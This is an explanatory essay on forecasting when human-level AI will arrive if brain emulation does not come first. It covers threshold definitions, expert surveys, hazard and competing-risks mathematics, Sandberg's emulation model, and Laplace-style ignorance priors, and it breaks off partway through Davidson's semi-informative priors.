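# Probability distributions for the arrival of human-level AI, assuming brain emulation does not come first

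## What is being forecast and how a distribution over dates works

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well or better. Researchers have published guesses at its arrival date since the field began in the 1950s. The question here is when it will arrive if whole-brain emulation (WBE) does not arrive first. WBE would mean scanning a particular brain in detail and simulating the result in software. Because WBE is another way to build a machine with human abilities, a forecast of de novo AI, which people design or train instead of copying from a brain, needs a stated rule for setting WBE aside.

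An arrival distribution gives a probability to each year in which human-level AI could arrive, and to the possibility that it never does. A single-year forecast leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answer to the main question gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who heard only "2047" would plan for a technology more than twenty years away, without knowing that the researchers saw a one in ten chance of it arriving within about four years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence will not come in 2027, or if it would fail should superintelligence come later.

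### Which event counts as arrival

Forecasters attach their probabilities to different events. Grace and colleagues asked about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). AGI is a popular term with no settled meaning, so the institute uses its own definition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

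| Threshold | Whom the AI must match or beat | At what work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than the workers |
| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than the workers |
| The 2026 panel's AGI | A 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times the cost of human labour |
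| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated |

HLMI and FAOL arrive when machines could feasibly do the work, even if nobody employs them, whereas the panel's AGI has to be on sale. The panellists are also predicting when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it first does. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* gives a hiring test for TED-AI, which an AI passes if an employer would strictly prefer it to any human expert, leaving aside narrow job-specific experience.

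The thresholds in a definition of human-level AI can be adjusted to suit the purpose of the forecast. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, proposed defining the milestone as a machine that matches the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. For someone who cares about the job market, he suggested 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and the same cost as a human worker. For someone who worries about losing control of AI, he suggested a short list of occupations such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, performance at the 90th percentile, and no cost limit. Machines meeting these three definitions could easily arrive decades apart.

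Forecasts can differ widely even for thresholds that seem similar. The survey's 50% date was 2047 for machines that can do every task (HLMI) and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation (FAOL), although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart.

A single forecaster will also give different dates for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Eli Lifland's April 2025 medians as 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for TED-AI. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. SAR is their name for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave TED-AI only a 35%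 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

People disagree about how long the second step will take. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because it can build its own successors. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with longer timelines doubt this link because AI may master AI research and still lack the data it needs in other fields. Evidence that AI research is speeding up does not address this doubt. A date for SAR is therefore a poor substitute for a date for human-level AI, and a forecaster who starts from one has to add a distribution for the time between the two.

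Old forecasts are especially easy to misread this way. The AI Futures Project graphs Daniel Kokotajlo's "AGI" medians back to 2018, but the entries don't all refer to the same event. The November 2020 entry comes from a remark about the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome, and the November 2023 entry comes from a remark about automating 99% of fully remote jobs.

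### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

Nobody has a good case that HLMI or FAOL has arrived. Both cover surgeons, truck drivers and electricians as well as programmers, and no set of machines does all that work better and more cheaply than people. TED-AI has apparently not arrived either. Lifland and colleagues, who are among those most inclined to expect it soon, still treated it as a future event on 10 November 2026.

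The panel's AGI has probably not been achieved yet, though this is a closer call. The median expert on the panel placed it decades away in April and May 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's scores for the model: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. None of these scores compares the model with a 90th-percentile employee, so they cannot establish whether it meets the panel's definition. But they show that its abilities are uneven, which matters because the definition includes the word "every" and so depends on the weakest ability.

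Muehlhauser predicted in 2016 that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on a list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. There are already signs of such unevenness. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 17 years to wire a new house and 27 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society cautions against treating what several systems can do between them as something any one of them can do. This distinction matters for the panel's threshold, which requires a single system, but much less for HLMI, which is defined in terms of machines in the plural.

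The current dispute is over weaker thresholds. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Neither defined the term, as AGI Society notes, and there is no generally accepted test. Scores on a single test can also depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's remark as a claim about history, well short of an official declaration, and settles on the term "proto-AGI". Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within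 Three Years*. By AGI, Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

Some people would date the event earlier still. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who helped found the field of AGI research, disagree. Bach says a truly intelligent system would learn more from far less reading, and Goertzel finds that Astra lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth, while the other two are talking about how well and how efficiently a system thinks, so they can agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about AGI. *A Definition of AGI* falls in between, with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated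 adult as its standard. A forecaster who adopts a threshold this low must allow that the date may already have passed. The four in the table still place it in the future.

### Reading a distribution

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving within fifty years and a 20% chance of never arriving. The numbers below are invented.

| Decade | Arrival in this decade | Arrival by its end | No arrival by its end | Chance of arrival in this decade, given none before |
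|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2037–2046 | 28% | 48% | 52% | 35% |
| 2047–2056 | 16% | 64% | 36% | 31% |
| 2057–2066 | 10% | 74% | 26% | 28% |
| 2067–2076 | 6% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Never | 20% | | | |

The *density*, f(t), is probability per unit of time. In 2037–2046 it averages 2.8% a year, its highest average in the table. Adding up the density from the start to date t gives the *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), F(t), the probability that arrival has happened by then. The *survival probability*, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that it has not.

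A *percentile* is the date at which the CDF reaches a given percentage, and the *median* is the 50th percentile. If the probability spreads evenly within each decade, this forecaster's 10th percentile is the end of 2031 and the median is early 2048. The forecast has no 90th percentile because the CDF stops at 80%.

The last column is closely related to the *hazard rate*, h(t) = f(t) / S(t), which is the probability of arrival in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet, per unit of time. For the second decade, the column gives 28 / 80 = 35%, which is what a constant hazard of about 4.3% a year would produce. The hazard and the survival probability can each be calculated from the other, since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard accumulated up to date t. Arrival is eventually certain if H(t) grows without limit, but if H(t) levels off, there is some probability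 that human-level AI never arrives. Here H(t) levels off at 1.61, so that probability is exp(−1.61), or 20%.

The hazard in the table peaks and then falls, although the forecaster doesn't assume that AI research gets harder after 2046. It falls because the forecaster gives more probability to "never" as time passes without human-level AI. "Never" starts at 20%. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2046, "never" rises to 38% (20 of the remaining 52 points), so arrival in the next decade looks less likely than it would otherwise.

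Published forecasts often obscure the probability of "never". The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a median year of 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. The heading gives the median forecast as 2050, but the overall chance of AGI by that year is about 40% (half of 80%) and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail, to three points from each respondent and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so their method assigns no probability to "never", whatever the respondents believed.

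### Why the most likely year comes too early

Distributions over arrival dates tend to skew to the right because the event cannot happen before today but could be delayed indefinitely. In 2016, for example, Muehlhauser's 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years.

In a right-skewed distribution, the most likely date (the *mode*), the median and the mean usually come in that order. For the invented forecaster, counting only the 80% of cases in which human-level AI arrives, the peak decade centres on the start of 2042, the median is early 2044 and the mean is early 2046. The mean is also sensitive to very late dates. If the 6% of probability in the last decade moved a hundred years later, the mean would move to late 2053, but the mode and the median would not change. If the "never" cases are included, there is no finite mean, which is a good reason to quote medians and percentiles.

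The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) built a detailed scenario around the year the group thought most likely for AGI (the mode), but their medians were somewhat later. When the group published new forecasts the following winter, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, compared the old mode with the new medians and reported a long delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay about a year shorter than the one reported.

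### Catastrophes and deliberate halts

Most forecasts also assume something about the world outside the laboratories. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues told respondents to suppose that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", wording that Müller and Bostrom had used in an earlier survey of leading AI scientists. The FAOL question did not include this condition. Societal collapse clearly counts as such a disruption, but each respondent had to decide whether a government moratorium on AI does. The condition makes forecasts earlier because it rules out only negative disruptions. Muehlhauser's list of possible disruptions includes collapse and a loss of willingness to continue with AI, but also breakthroughs in neuroscience and human enhancement, which would speed up research.

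The AI Futures Project has used more than one condition for its forecasts. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the group published in August, its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none. Its dates are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, and comparisons with its older dates need to account for this change.

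To turn a conditional forecast into one about the actual world, the forecaster has to account for the possibilities that the condition excluded. Their effect depends on whether they prevent arrival or only delay it. Suppose the invented table assumes no catastrophe, and the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that one will permanently end AI research before human-level AI arrives. Every entry in the CDF falls by a tenth of its value, the median moves from early 2048 to late 2051, and the probability of "never" rises from 20% to 28%. Suppose instead that governments are certain to halt all progress from 2037 to 2046 and then let it resume. Every arrival date after 2036 moves ten years later, so the median becomes early 2058, but the probability of "never" stays at 20%.

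Shrinking every entry by the same tenth assumes that the chance of a catastrophe does not depend on the speed of AI progress. That is hard to believe for a deliberate halt, because governments and companies are most likely to stop when human-level AI looks close. A halt would therefore take more probability from the early years than from the late ones. Lifland and colleagues cite the prospect of a SAR in 2027 as a reason for an industry-wide pause. If that pause happened, 2027 could pass without a SAR and their forecast would not have failed, because it assumes no such slowdown.

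## Taking brain emulation out of the forecast

Users of The Uncertain Future, a web tool from 2009, entered one probability distribution for the arrival of brain emulation and another for human-level AI of any other kind, and the tool combined the two. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, the tool's makers, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), objected that the best-known futurists each described a single scenario, often confidently and in contradiction to one another. Users had to give a distribution for every quantity, even if they had a favourite value. Many then found that they had given the scenario they thought most likely less than half of their total probability.

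The questionnaire had four parts: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual, what a catastrophe would do to the research, and how much "brain-boosting methods" would speed it up (The Uncertain Future, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*). The tool treated a speed-up as time running faster, so researchers working at double speed would cover twenty years of expected progress in ten (The Uncertain Future, *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*). Splitting the question this way lets two people who disagree about the date find the component they disagree about. It also works as a check, because someone whose overall impression differs wildly from the total of the pieces must have got at least one of them wrong (The Uncertain Future, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

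### How the tool built its two distributions

According to *A5 Math*, one of the tool's technical pages, the tool calculated the probability of brain-copying AI by a given year by multiplying the probabilities that AI is possible at all, that the best-funded project has enough hardware by then, and that neuroscientists know enough by then. If these were 90%, 60% and 30% for 2040, the tool would give a 16% chance of brain-copying AI by that year. It calculated the hardware probability from three distributions, for computing power per dollar, the project's budget and the computing power a brain simulation needs.

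The makers did not break down the other kind of AI in this way. Users instead chose a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This distribution has one hump and a long right tail, and it suits quantities that are the product of many independent factors. It needs a starting point before which the event is impossible, which the makers set at 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began.

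Users with no view of their own could load a preset that the makers had derived from a well-known researcher's published remark. John McCarthy's preset, for example, is 2.30 and 0.2, which *A6 Math* confirms are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the number of years after 1950. The logarithms must be to base 10. In base 10, the mean of 1.8976 in Ray Kurzweil's preset for brain-copying AI gives 79 years and so 2029, the date Kurzweil had named, whereas natural logarithms would give 1957.

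| Preset for AI that does not copy the brain | Remark behind it | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | Maybe five years, maybe 500, though probably not that long (2002) | 2061 | 2150 | 2310 |
| Douglas Hofstadter | There is still a very long way to go (2008) | 2060 | 2098 | 2149 |
| Nick Bostrom | Less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033 | 2005 | 2050 | 2130 |
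| Hans Moravec, on robots | Fully intelligent robots before 2050 | 2028 | 2040 | 2054 |
| Hans Moravec, on hardware | The brain's computing power is about 100 trillion operations a second | 2010 | 2020 | 2031 |

The presets are the makers' interpretations of the remarks, and some fit badly. McCarthy thought AI might come within five years, but his preset gives that about a 0.3% chance. Bostrom's preset puts about 13% of its probability before 2009, the year the tool appeared, though human-level AI had not arrived by then. Moravec's hardware estimate was of how much computing power a brain has, not of when programmers would know how to use that much. The spread in each preset is mostly guesswork, because the remarks rarely include one.

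To combine the two technologies, the tool added the probability that each had arrived by a given year and subtracted the probability that both had. It assumed that the two were independent, so the probability of both was the product of their individual probabilities. If one has a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and the other 40%, the chance of at least one is 30% + 40% − 12% = 58%. In the published equations, doubt about whether AI is possible in principle lowers the probability only in the brain-copying branch, so a user who was certain that AI is impossible could still load a preset for the other branch and get a rising curve.

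The tool's terms can also mislead readers. It used "neuromorphic" for AI that copies the brain in detail, while other authors use the word for AI loosely inspired by the brain. Its FAQ limited the other category to AI built without copying the brain's architecture, but the question on the site also included AI made by reverse-engineering the brain "at some broad level". Such AI counts as de novo AI, because building it doesn't require scanning a particular brain.

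### Three meanings of "if emulation does not come first"

The question about each technology assumed "business as usual", defined to include the absence of human-level AI. Each answer was therefore a latent arrival time, the date when one technology would arrive if its rival never did. This is a reasonable way to set emulation aside, but there are others.

Statisticians call this a *competing risks* problem. In the standard medical example, a patient who dies of a heart attack will never die of cancer, so a doctor cannot learn from that patient how long death from cancer would have taken. De novo AI and emulation compete in the same way to be the first human-level AI. Someone who asks when AI will arrive "if emulation does not come first" could want any of three distributions.

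The *latent distribution* gives the probability that AI would have arrived by date t in a world without emulation. The *AI-first distribution* gives the probability that AI has arrived by date t, given that it arrives before emulation. The *cumulative incidence* is the probability that AI has arrived by date t and did so before emulation. Unlike the other two, it includes the cases in which emulation comes first and counts them as failures.

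Suppose AI has a constant hazard rate of a = 3% a year, emulation has a constant hazard rate of e = 1% a year, and their arrival times are independent.

| | Latent distribution | AI-first distribution | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 − exp(−at) | 1 − exp(−(a + e)t) | a/(a + e) × [1 − exp(−(a + e)t)] |
| Within 10 years | 26% | 33% | 25% |
| Within 20 years | 45% | 55% | 41% |
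| Within 50 years | 78% | 86% | 65% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Median | 23.1 years | 17.3 years | 27.5 years |

The latent median is ln 2 / 0.03, or 23.1 years. The AI-first median is ln 2 / 0.04, or 17.3 years. AI research is no faster in this case, but the median is earlier because of selection. When AI takes longer to arrive, emulation has more time to get there first, so counting only the cases where AI comes first tends to exclude the slow ones.

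The cumulative incidence never exceeds 75%, because emulation comes first in the other 25% of cases. It reaches 50% after 27.5 years, when exp(−0.04t) has fallen to one third. If emulation were at least as likely as AI to come first, the cumulative incidence would never reach 50%, so it would have no median.

The same beliefs about the two technologies thus produce medians ten years apart, depending on how a forecaster interprets the condition that emulation does not come first. The AI-first distribution is perhaps the most literal reading, but it is the easiest to misuse. If the hazard for emulation rose from 1% to 3% and the hazard for AI did not change, the AI-first median would fall from 17.3 years to 11.6. A reader could easily mistake this for faster progress in AI research. The latent distribution is better for comparing forecasts of de novo AI or testing them against trends in AI.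 The cumulative incidence is better for planning, as long as the corresponding figure for emulation is given with it.

The choice matters much less when one technology is far ahead. With hazards of 10% a year for AI and 0.5% for emulation, AI comes first about 95% of the time. The latent median is then 6.9 years, the AI-first median 6.6 and the cumulative-incidence median 7.1. Few forecasters could credibly claim to predict the date to within six months, so they can ignore the distinction here.

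### When the two dates are linked

All of these calculations assume independence, which the tool's makers admitted was unrealistic. If scientific progress is generally faster than a user expects, both technologies will tend to come early, and if it stalls, both will tend to come late. An independent model therefore gives too little probability to very early dates and to long stagnation. For example, if each technology has a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, the chance that at least one arrives by then is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if they always arrive together.

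The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that the link cannot be measured from records of competing risks. For any pair of linked latent times, there is an independent pair that would produce exactly the same records of which event came first and when.

If someone could watch 10,000 copies of a world where the annual hazards are 3% for AI and 1% for emulation, AI would come first in about 7,500 of them and emulation in about 2,500. The observer could calculate the AI-first distribution and the cumulative incidence directly. The latent distribution also depends on when AI would have arrived in the 2,500 worlds where emulation came first, which can't be observed. The same 10,000 records are consistent with a latent median of 17.3 years if AI was always about to arrive when emulation did, 23.1 years if the two arrival times are independent, and 27.5 years if AI would never have arrived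 in those 2,500 worlds.

Unlike this observer, real forecasters have only one world to study, and neither technology has arrived in it, so they have to judge the link from what the technologies have in common. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, examined what three routes need: de novo AI in a narrower sense than the one used here, brain-inspired AI, and emulation. All three need computing hardware. Brain-inspired AI and emulation also need neuroscience, though brain-inspired AI needs more understanding of principles and emulation needs more knowledge of detail. Emulation probably also needs more hardware, because it has to simulate details that a designer could leave out, and Eth thinks it will need nanoscale probes that can study synapses in a living brain.

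These shared inputs make the two dates positively correlated, but they do not help both technologies equally. If a neuroscientist works out how the cortex learns, AI designers can use the finding at once, while people trying to emulate a brain still have to scan one. Eth notes that progress towards emulation will often be progress towards brain-inspired AI too. A surge in neuroscience could therefore bring both dates forward with AI still arriving first.

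Competition for money and chips has the opposite effect. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, while work specifically on emulation gets perhaps tens of millions a year. An investor who moves to AI, or an AI laboratory that buys up the available chips, speeds up AI and slows emulation. This effect is probably weaker than that of shared hardware and science, so the link between the two technologies is more likely positive than negative, but no one has quantified it.

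### How close emulation is

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) is the fullest published attempt to estimate when brain emulation will arrive. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives once there is affordable hardware, a method of scanning a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

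Each run begins by drawing the level of detail needed to simulate the brain, from a distribution centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons. That level determines how much computing power the project needs. The budget is anywhere from a million to a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to historical data on the price of computing, so progress eventually levels off. Serious work on scanning starts at a random date within thirty years and takes ten years, give or take ten. The neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more, with a spread of thirty years.

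Across 100,000 runs, the median arrival date was 2064, with quartiles at 2053 and 2080. The probability of arrival before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The median of 2064 applies only if emulation arrives at all. In 20% of the runs, computers never became good enough, so the chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40%, and it does not reach 50% until the early 2070s. Sandberg warns against taking the 20% seriously as an estimate of the chance that emulation never arrives, and the model leaves out other ways it could fail. The model assumes that a brain can run on a computer and that a scan can capture what matters, and it omits laws or public revulsion that might stop people from trying. Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, with the advantage that anyone can see and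 change them.

Twelve years later, nobody has fully emulated the brain of any animal. One of the most advanced attempts, BAAIWorm, simulates *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. It reproduces the worm's basic movements, but it cannot learn because the connections between its simulated neurons are fixed. It also doesn't correspond to any individual worm. Researchers have had a wiring diagram for this species for nearly forty years. They completed one for the adult fruit fly in 2024 but do not yet have one for a mouse.

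A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At present speeds, imaging a whole brain with electron microscopes would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. A newer technique swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under light microscopes. Combined with faster optics, it might reduce the requirement to about 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion.

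Working out how a brain rewires itself may be harder than scanning it. A scan captures the wiring at one moment, but a brain keeps changing its wiring as it learns. The equations for how a neuron responds over milliseconds are well established, but the rules for how synapses change over hours and days are not. Researchers can't easily discover these rules by watching, because the methods that show individual synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue. Without the rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory or do a job.

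Max Schons gave dates for brain emulation in an article accompanying the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. These figures are optimistic, and Schons allows ten more years for the mouse and twenty to fifty more for the human. Even then, the result might be a generic brain with fixed connections rather than an emulation of a particular person.

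The late 2040s are a little earlier than Sandberg's first quartile, so the two forecasts are broadly compatible. The case for emulation arriving much sooner is weak. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on it, and a field that small could not make good use of a sudden billion dollars, because training people and building laboratories takes years.

Advanced AI would remove some of the obstacles to brain emulation, but it would have to arrive first. It could design better experiments and trace neurons through brain images, which would take people hundreds of billions of hours. Cultured neurons would still need at least a month or so to mature, and the tissue would still need chemical preparation. Even with superintelligent help and almost no mistakes, going from today's methods to a human emulation would probably take at least six months, and more likely over a year.

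The first emulation also might not count as human-level AI. On 2026 estimates, it would use 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour to run. Even at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, forty times what a senior professional might charge. That is well above the cost limits in the definitions of HLMI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI. Under those definitions, emulation would not count until it became far cheaper, which makes its effective arrival date later still. It would qualify under a much looser limit, such as Muehlhauser's 10,000 times the worker's cost.

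### Whether emulation is easier to predict

In the early 2010s Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had helped build The Uncertain Future, suggested that emulation might be more predictable than other kinds of AI. They reasoned that emulation depends mostly on scaling up existing technologies, such as microscopy and large simulations of the cortex, and so may be largely an engineering problem. Nobody knows what it takes to build de novo AI, so nobody can say how much groundwork remains.

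Sandberg's model is a good test of this claim because it separates the engineering from the science. Scanning, the part most like ordinary engineering, is the last obstacle in only 8% of runs. The neuroscience is the last obstacle four times as often, and Sandberg doubts that anyone can estimate how long it will take. To estimate this, forecasters would normally look at how long similar projects took, but they will not know which projects are similar until the work is well advanced.

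The date depends heavily on the data and the type of curve used to forecast hardware, even though hardware ought to be the predictable part, with decades of data behind it. When Sandberg reran the model with an older set of data on computing costs, the median moved from 2064 to 2059, but the share of runs in which hardware never became good enough rose from 20% to 51%. Emulation therefore became slightly earlier if it came, but much less likely to come at all. With the newer data and plain exponential curves in place of the S-shaped ones, the median moved to 2115. Sandberg says that the alternatives do not change the conclusions drastically. That may be true of the general picture, but the median date moves by more than half a century.

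The presets in The Uncertain Future support the same conclusion. For the date at which neuroscientists would know enough to copy a brain, users could choose a median of 2018 from Henry Markram of the Blue Brain project, 2029 from Kurzweil, or 2030, which the makers inferred from an IBM simulation of half a mouse brain. The three dates are only twelve years apart, and the makers gave them narrow spreads. Markram's date has passed, and the other two look very unlikely to be met, since the field has not yet mapped a whole mouse brain. A fourth preset, based on the neurobiologist Steven Rose's view that the brain also computes above and below the level of neurons, has a median of 2266. The makers used this late date to stand for "never", which their curve could not represent.

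Current forecasts for emulation also look no narrower than those for AI. The middle half of Sandberg's distribution for emulation spans 27 years, from 2053 to 2080. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert's quartiles for AGI were 26 years apart. Both figures assume that the technology arrives. The first comes from a single author's model and the second from a survey, so their similarity is partly luck, but they don't support the idea that emulation is much more predictable than AI.

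Part of the old argument survives. People who work on emulation can list the remaining steps and measure some of what they require, such as the cost of imaging a cubic millimetre of tissue. They can rule out early dates with some confidence, because no project is about to supply thousands of microscopes and no one would sensibly scan a human brain before trying the method on a mouse. Late dates are much harder to rule out, because discovering the rules of learning might take ten years or a hundred. Forecasters of de novo AI, by contrast, disagree even about whether it could arrive next year.

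### What the condition changes in late 2026

For most purposes, it is enough to rule out early emulation. At any date, the latent distribution for AI and its cumulative incidence differ by the probability that emulation came first and AI would have followed by then. This difference cannot exceed the probability that emulation has arrived by that date. In Sandberg's main model, the limit is 2.4 percentage points in 2040, however closely the two technologies are linked. Assuming that emulation does not come first makes no visible difference to the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who think TED-AI could well arrive before 2028.

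The correction matters more to someone with late dates. The median expert's answers on the 2026 panel imply roughly a 60% chance of AGI by 2065 (three quarters of 80%). If we treat that as a latent distribution and combine it with Sandberg's model, assuming independence and counting the 20% of runs that never succeed, emulation comes first in about seven of those 60 points. That leaves about a 53% chance that AI has arrived first by 2065. This figure is rough, and the correction is probably too large. If AI still hasn't arrived by the 2060s, one likely reason is that computing stopped getting cheaper, which would also delay emulation in most of Sandberg's runs.

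## Priors based only on the years without success

The simplest starting point for forecasting human-level AI without brain emulation is an ignorance prior, which uses only the fact that people have tried to build such AI for some time and have not succeeded. Most authors count from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. That gives seventy years without success by the end of 2026.

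### Laplace's rule and Gott's argument

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a probability from an unbroken record. His example was the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. For AI, the method assumes that every year has the same unknown probability p of success, and that before 1956 every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

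For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1). Before anyone started, then, the chance of 70 failures was 1/71, and the chance of 70 + m failures was 1/(71 + m). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more failures after the 70 that have already happened, which is 71/(71 + m). The rest is the chance of success:

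P(arrival within m years) = m / (71 + m)

Counting from the start of 2027, the probability of arrival under Laplace's rule reaches 10% after about 8 years (late 2034), 50% after 71 years (the end of 2097) and 90% after about 640 years (roughly 2665). The hazard rate falls over time, because each year without success is evidence that p, the yearly chance of success, is small. But it falls so slowly that the rule still makes eventual arrival certain.

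The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula in 1993 without using trials. His argument assumes that nothing is special about the moment when someone asks the question. The share of the total wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After 70 years, the remaining wait is shorter than m years if that share is more than 70/(70 + m), which has a probability of m/(70 + m).

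Both formulas describe a Pareto distribution, or come very close to one. It has a long tail but also a good deal of probability near the start. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, argued for this shape partly from Laplace's rule. According to *New Paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they concluded that it calls for more attention to short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. Laplace's rule gives arrival in the first eight years a 10% chance, while a bell curve with a median of 71 years and a standard deviation of 20 gives it less than 0.1%.

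### Why Laplace's rule is too optimistic

If every value of p is equally likely, the average is one half. Someone applying Laplace's rule in 1956 with one-year trials would therefore have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance (10/11) of arriving in the first ten. These probabilities are too high for an ambitious research project. They also depend on the arbitrary length of a trial; with one-month trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

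The choice of time unit hardly matters today. From the start of 2027, the chance of arrival within ten years is 12.3% with yearly trials and 12.5% with monthly ones. But the excessive optimism at the start still affects the result, because only the seventy years of failure have lowered the probability.

The same flaw shows up if the forecaster allows that human-level AI might be impossible. Suppose the forecaster gave this a 20% chance in 1956 and used Laplace's rule for the remaining 80%. Seventy straight years of failure are so unlikely under Laplace's rule that the chance of impossibility would now be 95%, which is far too strong a conclusion to draw from seventy years of research.

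Gott's argument has a similar weakness. If a building has stood for a month, the argument gives even odds that it will be gone within another month, even though we know that most buildings last for decades. Tom Davidson uses this example in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in which he tries to fix Laplace's rule by adding common-sense assumptions about how hard such projects are.

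### Davidson's repair

Davidson forecasts AGI, meaning one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI did not yet exist.

As in Laplace's rule, each trial has the same unknown chance of success, but the forecaster now chooses four inputs:

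- the *first-trial probability*, 1/N, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds
- the number of *virtual successes*, v, which controls how fast the forecaster loses confidence after failures
- the date at which trials begin
- what counts as a trial

The first two inputs fix a beta distribution, a flexible curve for an unknown probability. Its parameters work like imaginary observations made before the first real trial. Laplace's rule amounts to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success amounts to one success and 299 failures. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

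1 / (N + n/v)

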